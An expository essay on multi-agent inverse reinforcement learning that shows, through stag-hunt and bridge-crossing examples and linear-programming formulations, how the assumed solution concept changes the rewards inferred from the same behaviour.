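# How much do rewards inferred from multi-agent behaviour depend on the assumed solution concept?

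## Inferring rewards from several agents, and what a solution concept adds

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Biologists have used the inverse method to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to score.

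The standard setting for one agent is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards.

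Inferring a reward from a policy requires an assumption about how the reward produced the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. In the simplest model, the agent acts optimally. In another, Boltzmann rationality, the agent takes every action with nonzero probability but favours those with higher Q-values.

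When there are several agents, the value of an action to one agent depends on what the others do. For example, pulling out at a junction is a good idea if the other driver brakes. The behavioural model therefore has to include a solution concept, the rule that determines which joint behaviour counts as the outcome of a game with given rewards. A reward inferrer is an algorithm that takes demonstrations (the recorded behaviour of all the agents, or their policies) and an assumed solution concept, and returns a reward for each agent.

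### Four solution concepts

In a normal-form game, which has one step, each of $n$ agents picks an action, forming a joint action $a=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$, and agent $i$ receives $R^i(a)$. The superscript $-i$ means everyone except $i$. A Markov game (also called a stochastic game) adds states, and the joint action also affects which state comes next. The one-step definitions carry over. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) explain in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* that a Markov game is in equilibrium exactly when the game at each state is in equilibrium, with Q-values replacing the one-step rewards.

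Under the central-controller assumption, one planner chose everybody's action to maximise the sum of their rewards:

$$a^\star \in \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^n R^i(a).$$

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount that the earliest extension of inverse reinforcement learning to several agents, by Natarajan and colleagues in 2010, used a central controller. The controller maximises the sum of the agents' rewards, which Lin and colleagues compare to a basketball team that plays for total points and ignores each player's own tally. Shifting reward from one agent to another in any outcome leaves the controller's choice unchanged, so demonstrations interpreted this way carry no information about how reward is divided among the agents. That division has to come from another source, such as a prior.

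In a Nash equilibrium the agents choose independently, each with its own strategy $\pi^i$ (a probability for each action), and nobody gains by deviating alone. Writing $R^i(\pi)$ for expected reward, the condition is

$$R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) \;\ge\; R^i(b^i,\pi^{-i}) \quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } b^i.$$

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form that is more convenient for inference, in which all the actions an agent ever plays earn it the same expected reward and the actions it never plays earn no more.

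A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, give the picture of a traffic light. Some device draws a joint action from a distribution $\sigma$ and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent does better by departing from the part it hears:

$$\sum_{a^{-i}} \sigma(a^i,a^{-i})\,\bigl[R^i(a^i,a^{-i})-R^i(b^i,a^{-i})\bigr]\;\ge\;0 \quad\text{for all } i,\,a^i,\,b^i.$$

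Every Nash equilibrium passes this test too, as the special case in which the draws are independent.

The logit response allows for mistakes. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected reward, at a rate set by a precision parameter $\lambda$:

$$\pi^i(a^i)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\lambda R^i(a^i,\pi^{-i})\bigr)}{\sum_{b^i}\exp\bigl(\lambda R^i(b^i,\pi^{-i})\bigr)}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a best response. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) derive the same formula by assuming the agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness equal to the entropy of its strategy divided by $\lambda$. When all the agents respond to one another this way, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal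 form games*.

Nash equilibrium and logit response can imply very different rewards for the same action frequencies. Suppose an agent plays one action 90% of the time and another 10%. Under Nash equilibrium, both actions must have the same expected reward, whereas under a logit response with precision 1, the common action's expected reward is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

Regret measures how far some behaviour is from equilibrium. It is the most an agent could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs:

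$$\mathrm{Reg}^i(\pi)=\max_{b^i}R^i(b^i,\pi^{-i})-R^i(\pi).$$

Behaviour is a Nash equilibrium when every agent's regret is zero. For correlated play, Waugh and colleagues use a finer version of regret, which measures how much an agent could gain from rules like "whenever the device signals $x$, play $y$". Bergerault and colleagues point out that regret assumes the other agents' behaviour stays fixed when one agent deviates, though in practice they may react.

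### One reward table, several equilibria

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag takes both of them. A hare takes one.

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunter: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hare would get 1 less. Both hunting hare is another, since a hunter who went after the stag alone would get nothing. In a third, each hunter picks stag with probability 3/4. There are infinitely many correlated equilibria, including a coin toss that sends both hunters after the stag or both after hares. A central controller has only one optimal choice, stag for both, which gives a total of 8.

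In the stag hunt, noise in the agents' choices guarantees a unique equilibrium only when there is enough of it. At precision 1, the game has a single logit equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability of about 0.06. At precision 4, where choices are less noisy, it has three, with stag probabilities of about 0.97, 0.87 and nearly zero. Freihaut and Ramponi recommend entropy-regularised games, whose agents play logit responses, on the ground that they guarantee a unique equilibrium, but that guarantee fails for the stag hunt at precision 4.

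This matters for reward inference because the method has to estimate how likely the demonstrations are under given rewards. Suppose both hunters go for hare. In the table above, that is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both going for stag, and the Nash concept doesn't assign a probability to either. Lin and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian inference in general-sum games, where the likelihood has no clear form until someone specifies which equilibrium the agents would have played. An inference method therefore also needs an equilibrium selection rule, whether or not its designers write one down. Solving the game again with the recovered rewards requires such a rule too, because the solver has to choose an equilibrium. Bergerson (2021), in the review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists the lack of any selection mechanism among the practical limits of Nash equilibrium.

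A popular rule, which game theorists call utilitarian, is to pick the equilibrium with the highest total reward. The utilitarian Nash equilibrium has the highest total among Nash equilibria, and the utilitarian correlated equilibrium, which Lin and colleagues take from Greenwald and Hall's *Correlated Q-Learning* (2003), has the highest total among correlated equilibria. The best correlated equilibrium has at least as high a total as the best Nash equilibrium, and a central controller does at least as well as either. In the stag hunt, all three have both players hunt stag, so an observer could not tell them apart from demonstrations of successful stag hunting. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a central controller would have both players cooperate, while the only equilibrium, Nash or correlated, is for both to defect.

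Lin and colleagues state that the utilitarian equilibria exist and are unique in every game. They do exist, but they need not be unique, because different behaviours can achieve the same highest total reward. For example, two people walking towards each other down a corridor do equally well if both keep left or both keep right.

The rule also depends on parts of the reward table that don't affect the agents' incentives. If each hunter gets 2 more whenever the other hunts hare, the game keeps the same three Nash equilibria, because neither hunter controls their own bonus and every comparison between a hunter's own two actions is unchanged. But mutual hare hunting now totals 10 against 8 for mutual stag hunting, so the utilitarian choice switches from stag to hare. An inferrer that assumes utilitarian selection will therefore infer something about these bonuses from the agents' behaviour, and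 that inference will be unfounded if the agents did not select that way.

Whether real agents would select that way depends on how they came to their strategies. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) surveys learning rules in which players make occasional mistakes. Some of these rules favour the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Log-linear learning, in which players take turns to revise their action by a logit response, instead maximises a "potential" that tracks each player's gain from switching. In the stag hunt it settles on hare, because a hunter gains 3 by switching to hare when the other hunts hare, but only 1 by switching to stag when the other hunts stag. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit model also singles out one Nash equilibrium in almost all games as the noise vanishes. In the stag hunt this is also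 hare.

### Ambiguity and misspecification

It is easy to run together two ways in which a recovered reward can be wrong.

One problem is ambiguity. Even with the right solution concept and unlimited data, many different rewards fit the observed behaviour. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) gives the extreme case: if every outcome pays every agent zero, any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. Less trivial cases do more harm. Freihaut and Ramponi consider an observer who sees both hunters go for stag. The observer learns only that each hunter likes the shared stag at least as much as switching to hare alone. Each hunter's rewards when the other hunts hare could be anything. One of their reward tables that fits this behaviour gives both hunters 2 for a shared stag. If only one hunts hare, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both hunt hare, each gets −10. Mutual hare hunting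 is no longer an equilibrium in this game, and there are two new equilibria in which exactly one hunter goes for the stag. If a solver picks one of these and the hunters play it in the original game, shown in the earlier table, the stag hunter gets 0 but would have got 3 by hunting hare. The regret is therefore 3, even though the solution concept was right and the inferred rewards fit the behaviour perfectly.

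Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard single-agent models, ambiguity in the inferred reward does no harm as long as the reward is used only in the environment where the agent learned it. Ambiguity can do harm in games because equilibria differ in value, whereas all of a single agent's optimal policies have the same value.

Logit responses also leave the rewards ambiguous. The log-ratio of two action probabilities gives only $\lambda$ times the difference in expected rewards, so doubling the rewards and halving the precision $\lambda$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Those expected rewards are also averages over what the other agents were doing at the time. Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games no number of observations of one fixed pair of policies is enough to guarantee good decisions later.

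*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) deals with ambiguity by returning the whole set of feasible rewards, as Barbara and colleagues do. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, returns one representative reward that is compatible with the data but is not presented as the true one. More commonly, a designer adds a criterion for choosing among the feasible rewards. Barbara and colleagues list restricted families of payoffs, maximum entropy, and models of bounded rationality such as quantal response among the usual criteria. Quantal response fits oddly on this list because it narrows down the rewards by making a claim about how the agents behave, and that claim can be false.

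The other problem is misspecification, where the assumed solution concept is wrong. It can exclude the true rewards, whereas ambiguity leaves them among many other candidates. Suppose the hunters play the original table and settle on hare. An inferrer that assumes a central controller concludes that mutual hare hunting has the highest total reward of any outcome. In the true table, mutual hare hunting totals 6 and mutual stag hunting totals 8, so the inferrer excludes the true rewards before ranking any candidates, and further demonstrations of the same behaviour cannot bring them back.

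This misspecification is silent because it does not show up in the fit. Many reward tables, including the all-zero table, make mutual hare hunting the best total, so the algorithm satisfies every constraint and returns a reward. Lin and colleagues hold that the observer must know the solution concept in advance because the players' actions cannot reveal it. That is correct for the hare hunters but slightly too strong in general. Hunters who always match, half the time on stag and half on hare, are plainly not choosing independently.

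A small error in the assumed model of behaviour may cause a large error in the inferred reward. For a single agent, Skalse and Abate showed that standard models tolerate some kinds of misspecification, but even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

### The basic comparison

An experiment could measure the effect of the solution concept by using a game with known rewards and generating demonstrations under one solution concept. Several reward inferrers would receive the same demonstrations. The matched inferrer would assume the concept that generated the data, and the mismatched ones would assume something else. The experiment would then compare the rewards they return and the reoptimised policies, meaning the behaviour that comes from solving the game again with those rewards.

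The matched inferrer serves as a baseline because it will also make errors. Its assumed solution concept is correct, so its errors come from ambiguity and limited data. We can attribute only another inferrer's error beyond this baseline to the solution concept it assumes.

Comparing rewards number by number can mislead, because two tables may differ by a constant, by a change of scale, or by bonuses like the one in the stag hunt that depend only on the other agent's action, and still give each agent the same incentives under Nash equilibrium. Comparing policies avoids this but brings back the problem of equilibrium selection. If each recovered reward is solved with the inferrer's own solution concept, the experiment changes the inference and the solver at once. The choice of score also matters. Mutual hare hunting has zero regret but falls 2 short of the available 8, so it would look perfect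 in a comparison that reports regret alone.

The prior over rewards, the class of rewards considered and any regulariser (a penalty that favours, say, rewards with many zeros) tend to change along with the solution concept. Lin and colleagues, for instance, infer rewards under central control with a Gaussian prior, but under the utilitarian Nash and correlated equilibria they use a linear programme that favours large total rewards and can penalise non-zero ones. If two such methods infer different rewards, the solution concept is one of several possible causes.

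## A worked example: the same driving data read under four assumptions

Two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each either yields or goes. A driver who yields gets a reward of 0. A driver who goes gets 1 if the other yields and −c if both go, so c is each driver's penalty for a crash. The example is invented, and its numbers come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment.

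| | Second driver: yield | Second driver: go |
|---|---|---|
| First driver: yield | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First driver: go | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

An observer knows everything in this table except c and tries to infer c from what the drivers do. Leaving only one number unknown removes most of the usual ambiguity in reward inference. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use the same class of rewards and no prior or regulariser, so any differences in the inferred value of c come from the solution concept.

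There are two sets of demonstrations, both large enough that sampling error doesn't matter.

| | Both yield | Only first goes | Only second goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data A | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Data B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In data A each driver goes 20% of the time, independently of the other. In data B exactly one driver goes each time, as if a traffic light controlled the bridge.

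### Data A: independent drivers

Start with Nash equilibrium. Each driver sometimes yields and sometimes goes, so both actions must have the same expected reward. Yielding gives 0. Going gives 1 when the other driver yields (80% of the time) and −c when the other driver goes (20%). Hence

$$0.8-0.2c=0,\qquad c=4.$$

Correlated equilibrium imposes two conditions on each driver, one for each signal the driver might receive. A driver told to go must not prefer to yield, which requires 0.16 − 0.04c ≥ 0, or c ≤ 4. A driver told to yield must not prefer to go, which requires −0.64 + 0.16c ≥ 0, or c ≥ 4. Together, the two conditions give c = 4 again.

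The Nash and correlated-equilibrium readings agree because the drivers choose independently, so a driver's own signal carries no information about what the other will do. The probability of the signal then factors out of each correlated-equilibrium condition, leaving the Nash condition. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026), in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*, note more generally that if two signals leave a player with the same beliefs about everyone else, the player must be indifferent between the two recommended actions. An observer therefore couldn't tell from any amount of data like data A which of the two concepts was at work, but would infer the same c under either.

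Logit response gives a different answer. The log-odds of going must equal the precision λ times the expected advantage of going:

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\lambda\,(0.8-0.2c),\qquad c=4+\frac{6.93}{\lambda}.$$

The crash cost is about 10.9 at precision 1 and about 5.4 at precision 5. At precision 1, going has to be worse than yielding by an average of 1.39, whereas Nash equilibrium makes the two equal. A driver who goes meets another who goes only one time in five, so the crash cost has to be 6.93 higher than under Nash equilibrium to lower the average payoff from going by 1.39.

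The Nash and logit calculations both reproduce data A exactly, including the 4% of encounters that end in a crash. If the drivers really play logit responses at precision 1, an observer who assumes Nash equilibrium will underestimate the crash cost by a factor of almost three and will see no sign of the error in these data.

If the observer doesn't know the precision either, they have to infer both the crash penalty and the precision from one frequency, and every crash penalty above 4 fits data A at some precision. Fixing the reward for crossing alone at 1 doesn't resolve this, because it only rules out rescaling the rewards and the precision together, which is the central ambiguity in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025).

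Even this depends on the noise having the logit form. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that if the analyst can choose the distribution of the noise, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any one-step game, provided every action has some probability. To apply their construction to the bridge, suppose crashes cost nothing, so that going is better by 0.8 on average, and add a random mood to the value of yielding, worth +1 with probability 80% and −4 with probability 20%. The mood averages zero, and a driver with this mood goes exactly 20% of the time. Data A is then consistent with c = 0, which the logit formula rules out by assumption.

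A central controller cannot produce data A. The drivers' rewards total 0 if both yield, 1 if one goes and −2c if both go. Sending one driver across gives a higher total than holding both back, whatever c is, yet in data A both yield 64% of the time. An algorithm that enforced the controller's optimality conditions would find no solution, so its user would know that something was wrong.

The same happens if the observer assumes Nash or correlated equilibrium and adds the utilitarian selection rule. At c = 4 the behaviour in data A is an equilibrium, but its expected total is 0, while the equilibria in which one driver always goes have a total of 1. The observed behaviour is not the best equilibrium at any crash cost. The observer can therefore assume the right solution concept and still fail on data A because of the selection rule.

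Adding noise to the controller can hide the failure. Suppose the controller picks each joint action with a probability that rises exponentially with the total reward, at precision 1. Data A is then most likely when c is about 0.66. This model matches the 4% crash rate, because c affects only the reward for a crash, but it predicts that both drivers yield 15% of the time, when they actually do so 64% of the time. A maximum-likelihood algorithm would return 0.66 without warning, and its user would discover the problem only by comparing the predicted frequencies with the real ones.

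That last check also stops working if the observer allows the controller any table of team rewards, although this is not a like-for-like comparison because it changes the reward class as well as the solution concept. The noisy controller now fits data A perfectly. Relative to mutual yielding, which has the highest inferred reward, it assigns ln(16/64), about −1.39, to either driver going alone and ln(4/64), about −2.77, to both going. Since −2.77 is twice −1.39, each driver's going lowers the team's reward by 1.39 whether or not the other goes, so the table contains no extra penalty for a crash. A planner that optimised this table exactly would keep both drivers waiting at the bridge forever.

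### Whose crash cost is it?

We can't see a peculiarity of mixed Nash equilibrium in data A because the drivers behave identically. Suppose instead that the first driver goes 30% of the time and the second 50%, still independently, and that their crash costs can differ.

Under Nash equilibrium, each driver's indifference between going and yielding depends on how often the other driver goes. For the first driver, 0.5 − 0.5c₁ = 0, so c₁ = 1. For the second, 0.7 − 0.3c₂ = 0, so c₂ is about 2.33. The observer concludes that the second driver, who goes more often, has more to lose from a crash.

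Under a logit response at precision 1, the calculation also uses each driver's own frequency. The second driver goes half the time and so must be indifferent between going and yielding, which again gives c₂ = 2.33. The first driver goes less than half the time, so going must be worse than yielding, and c₁ is about 2.69. Changing the solution concept has reversed which driver appears to fear a crash more. It is now the more cautious driver, though both explanations match the frequencies exactly.

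Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, fitted such a model to 27 people who each made 20 crossings in front of a slow self-driving vehicle. They modelled each crossing as a sequence of yield-or-go decisions, solved for the mixed Nash equilibrium at each step, and measured the crash penalty in seconds of lost time. The penalty that best fitted the pedestrians' yielding was 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox had expected something like millions of seconds for a real collision. Their possible explanations include the low speeds, the pedestrians' confidence that a safety operator would stop the vehicle, and the "crash" in the model being partly an invasion of personal space.

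These are all plausible, but the solution concept could contribute too. The model assumes that both sides play optimally and have the same crash cost, while the vehicle in the experiment acted on a cost of 100 seconds. In a mixed equilibrium, as the bridge example shows, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's cost, so the assumption of equal costs matters when the observer attributes the 3 seconds to the pedestrians. A noisy-response model fitted to the same crossings could give a higher or lower estimate. In the one-step game, the logit estimate exceeds the Nash estimate only when drivers go less than half the time. If both drivers at the bridge went 80% of the time, the Nash estimate would be 0.25 and the logit estimate at precision 1 would be about −1.48, a negative cost that would imply the drivers like crashing.

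### Data B: drivers who take turns

In data B, a central controller must prefer the outcome where one driver goes over mutual yielding and over a crash. That outcome always beats mutual yielding, 1 to 0. It is at least as good as a crash if 1 ≥ −2c, so the observer learns only that c ≥ −1/2.

Correlated equilibrium gives a slightly stronger bound. Each driver can infer from their own instruction what the other will do. A driver told to go gains 1 by obeying. A driver told to yield would get −c by disobeying, so obeying is optimal only if c ≥ 0. The observer could also treat the data as a mixture of two Nash equilibria, one in which the first driver always goes and one in which the second always does. In each, the driver who yields must not gain by going, which again requires c ≥ 0.

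In one explanation a signal coordinates the drivers, and in the other they follow a convention that changes from one encounter to the next. Both produce the same joint frequencies, so an observer would need other evidence to distinguish them, such as what the drivers could see before they moved.

Now suppose the reward inferrer receives only each driver's separate frequency of going, which is 50%. Nash equilibrium requires 0.5 − 0.5c = 0, so c = 1. Logit response also gives c = 1 at any positive precision, because a driver who goes exactly half the time has log-odds of zero and must be indifferent between going and yielding. The two concepts gave different values of c for data A but give the same value here, and both wrongly assume that the drivers choose independently. Independent drivers who each go half the time would crash in 25% of encounters and both yield in another 25%, but neither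 outcome ever occurs in data B.

This error is easy to catch, since ten encounters with exactly one driver going each time would have a probability of only 1 in 1,024 if the drivers were independent. It goes unnoticed only if the algorithm discards the joint frequencies before anyone checks them. The consequences can be serious. Suppose the true crash penalty is 4, and a designer uses the estimate of 1 to programme cars for a bridge without a light. Each car would go half the time, independently of the other, and average 0.25 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.75 per encounter. Always yielding would give it 0, and the drivers in data B averaged 0.5.

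The weak bound from the central-controller assumption is risky because it allows crashes to have a small positive reward. At c = −1/4, each driver gets a reward of 0.25 from a crash. A controller would still send one car at a time, since that gives a total reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for a crash. But if the designer gave this reward to two cars that choose for themselves, each would do better by going, whatever the other did, so they would crash every time.

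An algorithm that has to return a single number needs something besides the inequality, usually a prior. Suppose the prior on c is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and data B is equally likely under every c that the solution concept allows. The posterior mean of c is then 8.0 under correlated equilibrium and 7.7 under central control. With a standard deviation of 1, the means are 0.80 and 0.51. Narrowing the prior therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of ten or more, a much larger change than switching between the two solution concepts makes.

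Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer's *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* replaces Nash equilibrium with rationalizability, a weaker assumption that requires only that each player's action be a sensible reply to some sensible belief about the others. At the bridge, going makes sense for a driver who expects the other to yield, and yielding makes sense for a driver who expects the other to go, provided that c is at least 0. Both data sets then imply only that c ≥ 0. The exact answer of 4 from data A therefore depended on assuming that the drivers' beliefs about each other were correct.

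### Doubling the gain from going

Return to data A and suppose that the reward for crossing alone rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because the drivers are now late for work. The crash cost stays the same. An observer who inferred c = 4 under Nash equilibrium solves

$$2(1-p)-4p=0,\qquad p=\tfrac13,$$

and predicts that each driver will go 33% of the time. An observer who inferred 10.9 under logit response at precision 1 solves

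$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=2(1-p)-10.9\,p$$

and gets about 24%. The predicted crash rates, which are the squares of these, are 11% and 6%. The two models were indistinguishable before the change, and now one predicts almost twice as many crashes as the other.

This comparison changes the inferrer and the solver together. All four combinations give a fuller picture:

| Crash cost used | Solved for Nash equilibrium | Solved for logit response, precision 1 |
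|---|---|---|
| 4 (inferred under Nash) | 33% | 40% |
| 10.9 (inferred under logit) | 15% | 24% |

With the solver held fixed, changing the inferred cost moves the prediction by 16 to 18 percentage points, roughly twice the difference between the two matched pairs. The errors partly cancel when an observer uses the same concept for inference and prediction. Someone who put a published logit estimate of c into a standard Nash solver would predict that drivers go 15% of the time, which is less often than they went before the reward for going doubled.

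Correlated equilibrium also gave c = 4, but it makes no single prediction without a rule for selecting an equilibrium. With the new rewards, the crash rate in a correlated equilibrium can be anything from 0, if a signal lets one driver through at a time, to 20%.

The 33% and 24% predictions also use a selection rule, because they assume the drivers will keep behaving alike. Both games have other equilibria. Under Nash, one driver could always go and the other always yield. Under logit response at precision 1, one driver could go about 88% of the time and the other almost never. As in the stag hunt, the number of logit equilibria depends on the precision, and *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) maps the same pattern for a similar game with a crash cost of 10.

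Watching the drivers after the change would help to settle the matter. With 400 observed decisions, the standard error on the frequency of going is a little over 2 percentage points, small enough to separate 24% from 33%. If the drivers still behave alike and their precision is unknown but constant, the logit model can predict anything between 20% (very noisy drivers) and 33% (nearly perfect ones), with 29% at precision 5. The new frequency would therefore determine the precision, which would in turn determine c.

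The assumption that precision stays constant may not hold, though. Haile and colleagues point out that most experimenters who fit logit models estimate a new precision for each set of payoffs, and they cite evidence that the noise needed to explain behaviour varies with the stakes. If doubling the reward also made the drivers twice as noisy, cutting their precision to 0.5, the logit prediction would be 29% rather than 24%. An observer who assumed constant precision would then infer a precision of 5 and a crash cost of about 5.4, half the true cost.

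Real drivers also vary more than this example allows, which gives researchers more behaviour to compare. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, fitted several behavioural models to about 44,000 decisions by some 4,000 road users at a busy intersection. The best fit came from a model in which drivers choose manoeuvres by a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (one without deliberate randomising) and make errors that depend on the payoffs. This ranking is evidence about which assumption suits that intersection, but by itself it doesn't measure how far the payoffs inferred under the other models would have been from the truth.

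### When more than one payoff is unknown

So far the observer has known the reward for crossing alone. Call it g and suppose that it is unknown too. Data A then gives one equation in two unknowns, even with the right solution concept and a known precision of 1:

$$0.8g-0.2c=-1.39.$$

The pairs (g = 1, c = 10.9) and (g = 5, c = 26.9) both fit the data, because a driver's behaviour reveals only an average of the two payoffs.

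To separate the two pairs, the observer needs to see the same driver face opponents who behave differently. Against opponents who go only 10% of the time, the driver would go 45% of the time under the first pair and 86% under the second. Against opponents who go 19% of the time, the figures are 22% and 26%. In principle, a change from 20% to 19% is enough to identify both payoffs, but it would take a very large number of observations.

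Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, prove general versions of both points for games with many states. Changing how actions affect future states cannot substitute for changes in the rival's behaviour, and when the rival's behaviour varies only a little, the payoffs are identified in theory but estimated very imprecisely. They illustrate this with American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters studied, so the data contain little evidence of how American behaves when Southwest is absent. Even the most precisely estimated of the Southwest-dependent differences in American's payoffs had an uncertainty interval almost six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

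In market entry, too, assuming the wrong solution concept can lead a researcher to infer the wrong direction for an effect. In *Discerning Solution Concepts*, Kashaev and Salcedo (2019) consider two firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each firm's cost is either favourable or unfavourable, and the firms know the costs but the researcher doesn't. Some markets have room for only one firm. Under pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, exactly one firm enters these markets. Under a more cautious concept, in which firms avoid any gamble on what the rival will do, neither enters. Kashaev and Salcedo show that the two concepts can produce the same frequencies of empty, single-firm and two-firm markets if the researcher who assumes Nash infers a smaller effect of competition on profits.

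Suppose a government offers the first firm a subsidy for entering markets that the second firm stays out of. Under Nash equilibrium, this can only reduce the number of markets without service. If the firms are cautious, the subsidy can still bring the first firm into markets where neither firm could have made a profit. But it also leaves some other markets without service, because the second firm entered them only when it was certain that the first would stay out, and the subsidy removes that certainty. When the costs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the second effect is larger whenever the competition effect exceeds about 0.67. A government that assumed Nash equilibrium would then leave more markets without service, even though its model fitted the data perfectly.

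## How central-control, Nash and correlated-equilibrium assumptions become algorithms

We could find the crash penalty at the bridge with one line of algebra because it was the only unknown. A Markov game has far more unknowns. One of the small grid games that Lin and colleagues use has 72 states and two players with four moves each. A player's reward can be different for every state and pair of moves, so each player has 1,152 unknown rewards.

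Methods for inferring rewards in such games mostly use constraints from the assumed solution concept to rule out some rewards, then apply a rule to select one of those that remain. The inputs are both players' policies, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each joint action), the discount factor $\gamma$ and the solution concept. The output is a reward vector for each player, $r^1$ and $r^2$. Lin and colleagues assume the policies and transition probabilities are known, though in practice an observer would have to estimate them from recorded play.

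### Turning equilibrium conditions into linear constraints

Computing an equilibrium from rewards is difficult because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Going from policies to rewards is easier, since both policies are already fixed. Let $V^i(s)$ be the discounted reward that player $i$ expects from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^i(s,a)$ be player $i$'s Q-value when the two players take joint action $a$ in that state. In matrix form,

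$$V^i=(I-\gamma G)^{-1}B\,r^i,\qquad Q^i=r^i+\gamma P\,V^i.$$

Here $B$ averages the rewards in each state over the joint actions that the players take there, $P$ contains the transition probabilities, $G$ contains the same probabilities averaged over the players' actions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The observer knows all of these matrices, so every Q-value is a known weighted sum of unknown rewards. The conditions of a solution concept are comparisons between Q-values, so each one is a linear inequality in the rewards. Standard software can handle thousands of such inequalities at once.

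Under the central-controller assumption, no joint action may have a higher total than the observed behaviour:

$$V^1(s)+V^2(s)\;\ge\;Q^1(s,a)+Q^2(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,\,a.$$

Because the Q-values are linear in the rewards, $r^1$ and $r^2$ enter this inequality only through their sum.

Nash equilibrium checks each player's own deviations against the other player's actual policy. For player 1,

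$$V^1(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,Q^1(s,b^1,a^2)\quad\text{for all } s,\,b^1,$$

and player 2 has a mirror-image condition. No inequality contains both players' rewards. Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, used this to infer each player's reward separately.

Correlated equilibrium makes the same comparison once for each action that the shared signal might recommend:

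$$\sum_{a^2}\pi(a^1,a^2\mid s)\,\bigl[Q^1(s,a^1,a^2)-Q^1(s,b^1,a^2)\bigr]\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for all } s,\,a^1,\,b^1.$$

This condition, $B$ and $G$ all depend on the joint probabilities of the two players' actions. Lin and colleagues define $B$ and $G$ by multiplying the players' separate policies, which is correct for independent players but gives the wrong values for players who follow a common signal.

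Lin and colleagues also consider two special kinds of Nash equilibrium. In an adversarial equilibrium, neither player would be hurt if the other changed its action, so player 1's reward must also satisfy

$$V^1(s)\;\le\;\sum_{a^1}\pi^1(a^1\mid s)\,Q^1(s,a^1,b^2)\quad\text{for all } s,\,b^2.$$

They suggest it for two electricity suppliers competing in a local market, where one gains at the other's expense but the rewards need not sum to zero. In a coordination equilibrium, each player gets the most that any joint action could give it, so $V^i(s)\ge Q^i(s,a)$ for both players and every $a$.

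These constraints leave very different amounts undetermined. Suppose each player has four moves and doesn't randomise. The Nash constraints then involve only the 4 of a player's 16 rewards in each state where the other player makes its observed move. The other 12 can take any value. A central controller could have chosen any of the 16 joint actions, so its constraints put an upper limit on the players' total reward for each one, but they don't limit either player's share.

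### Treating the other player as part of the environment

Lin and colleagues also run a single-agent method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as a benchmark. It treats player 2 as part of the environment and assumes player 1's reward depends only on the state and player 1's own action. Its constraints require player 1's policy to be optimal in that environment.

For player 1, the single-agent method makes the same behavioural assumption as Nash equilibrium but allows a smaller class of rewards. Both methods hold player 2's policy fixed while checking player 1's deviations, so substituting a reward that ignores player 2's action into the Nash constraints gives exactly the single-agent constraints. If the two methods return different rewards from the same demonstrations, the difference must come from the reward class or the rule for choosing among rewards that satisfy the constraints.

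The restriction matters when one player's action changes the value of the other's action. At the bridge, a single-agent inferrer assigns one reward to going and one to yielding, so it can't represent a crash penalty separately. Given data A, in which each driver goes 20% of the time, it infers that going and yielding are worth the same, which is true on average if the penalty is 4. If the other driver started going half the time, going would be worth −1.5 on average, but the inferred reward would stay the same.

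### Which rewards fit which assumption

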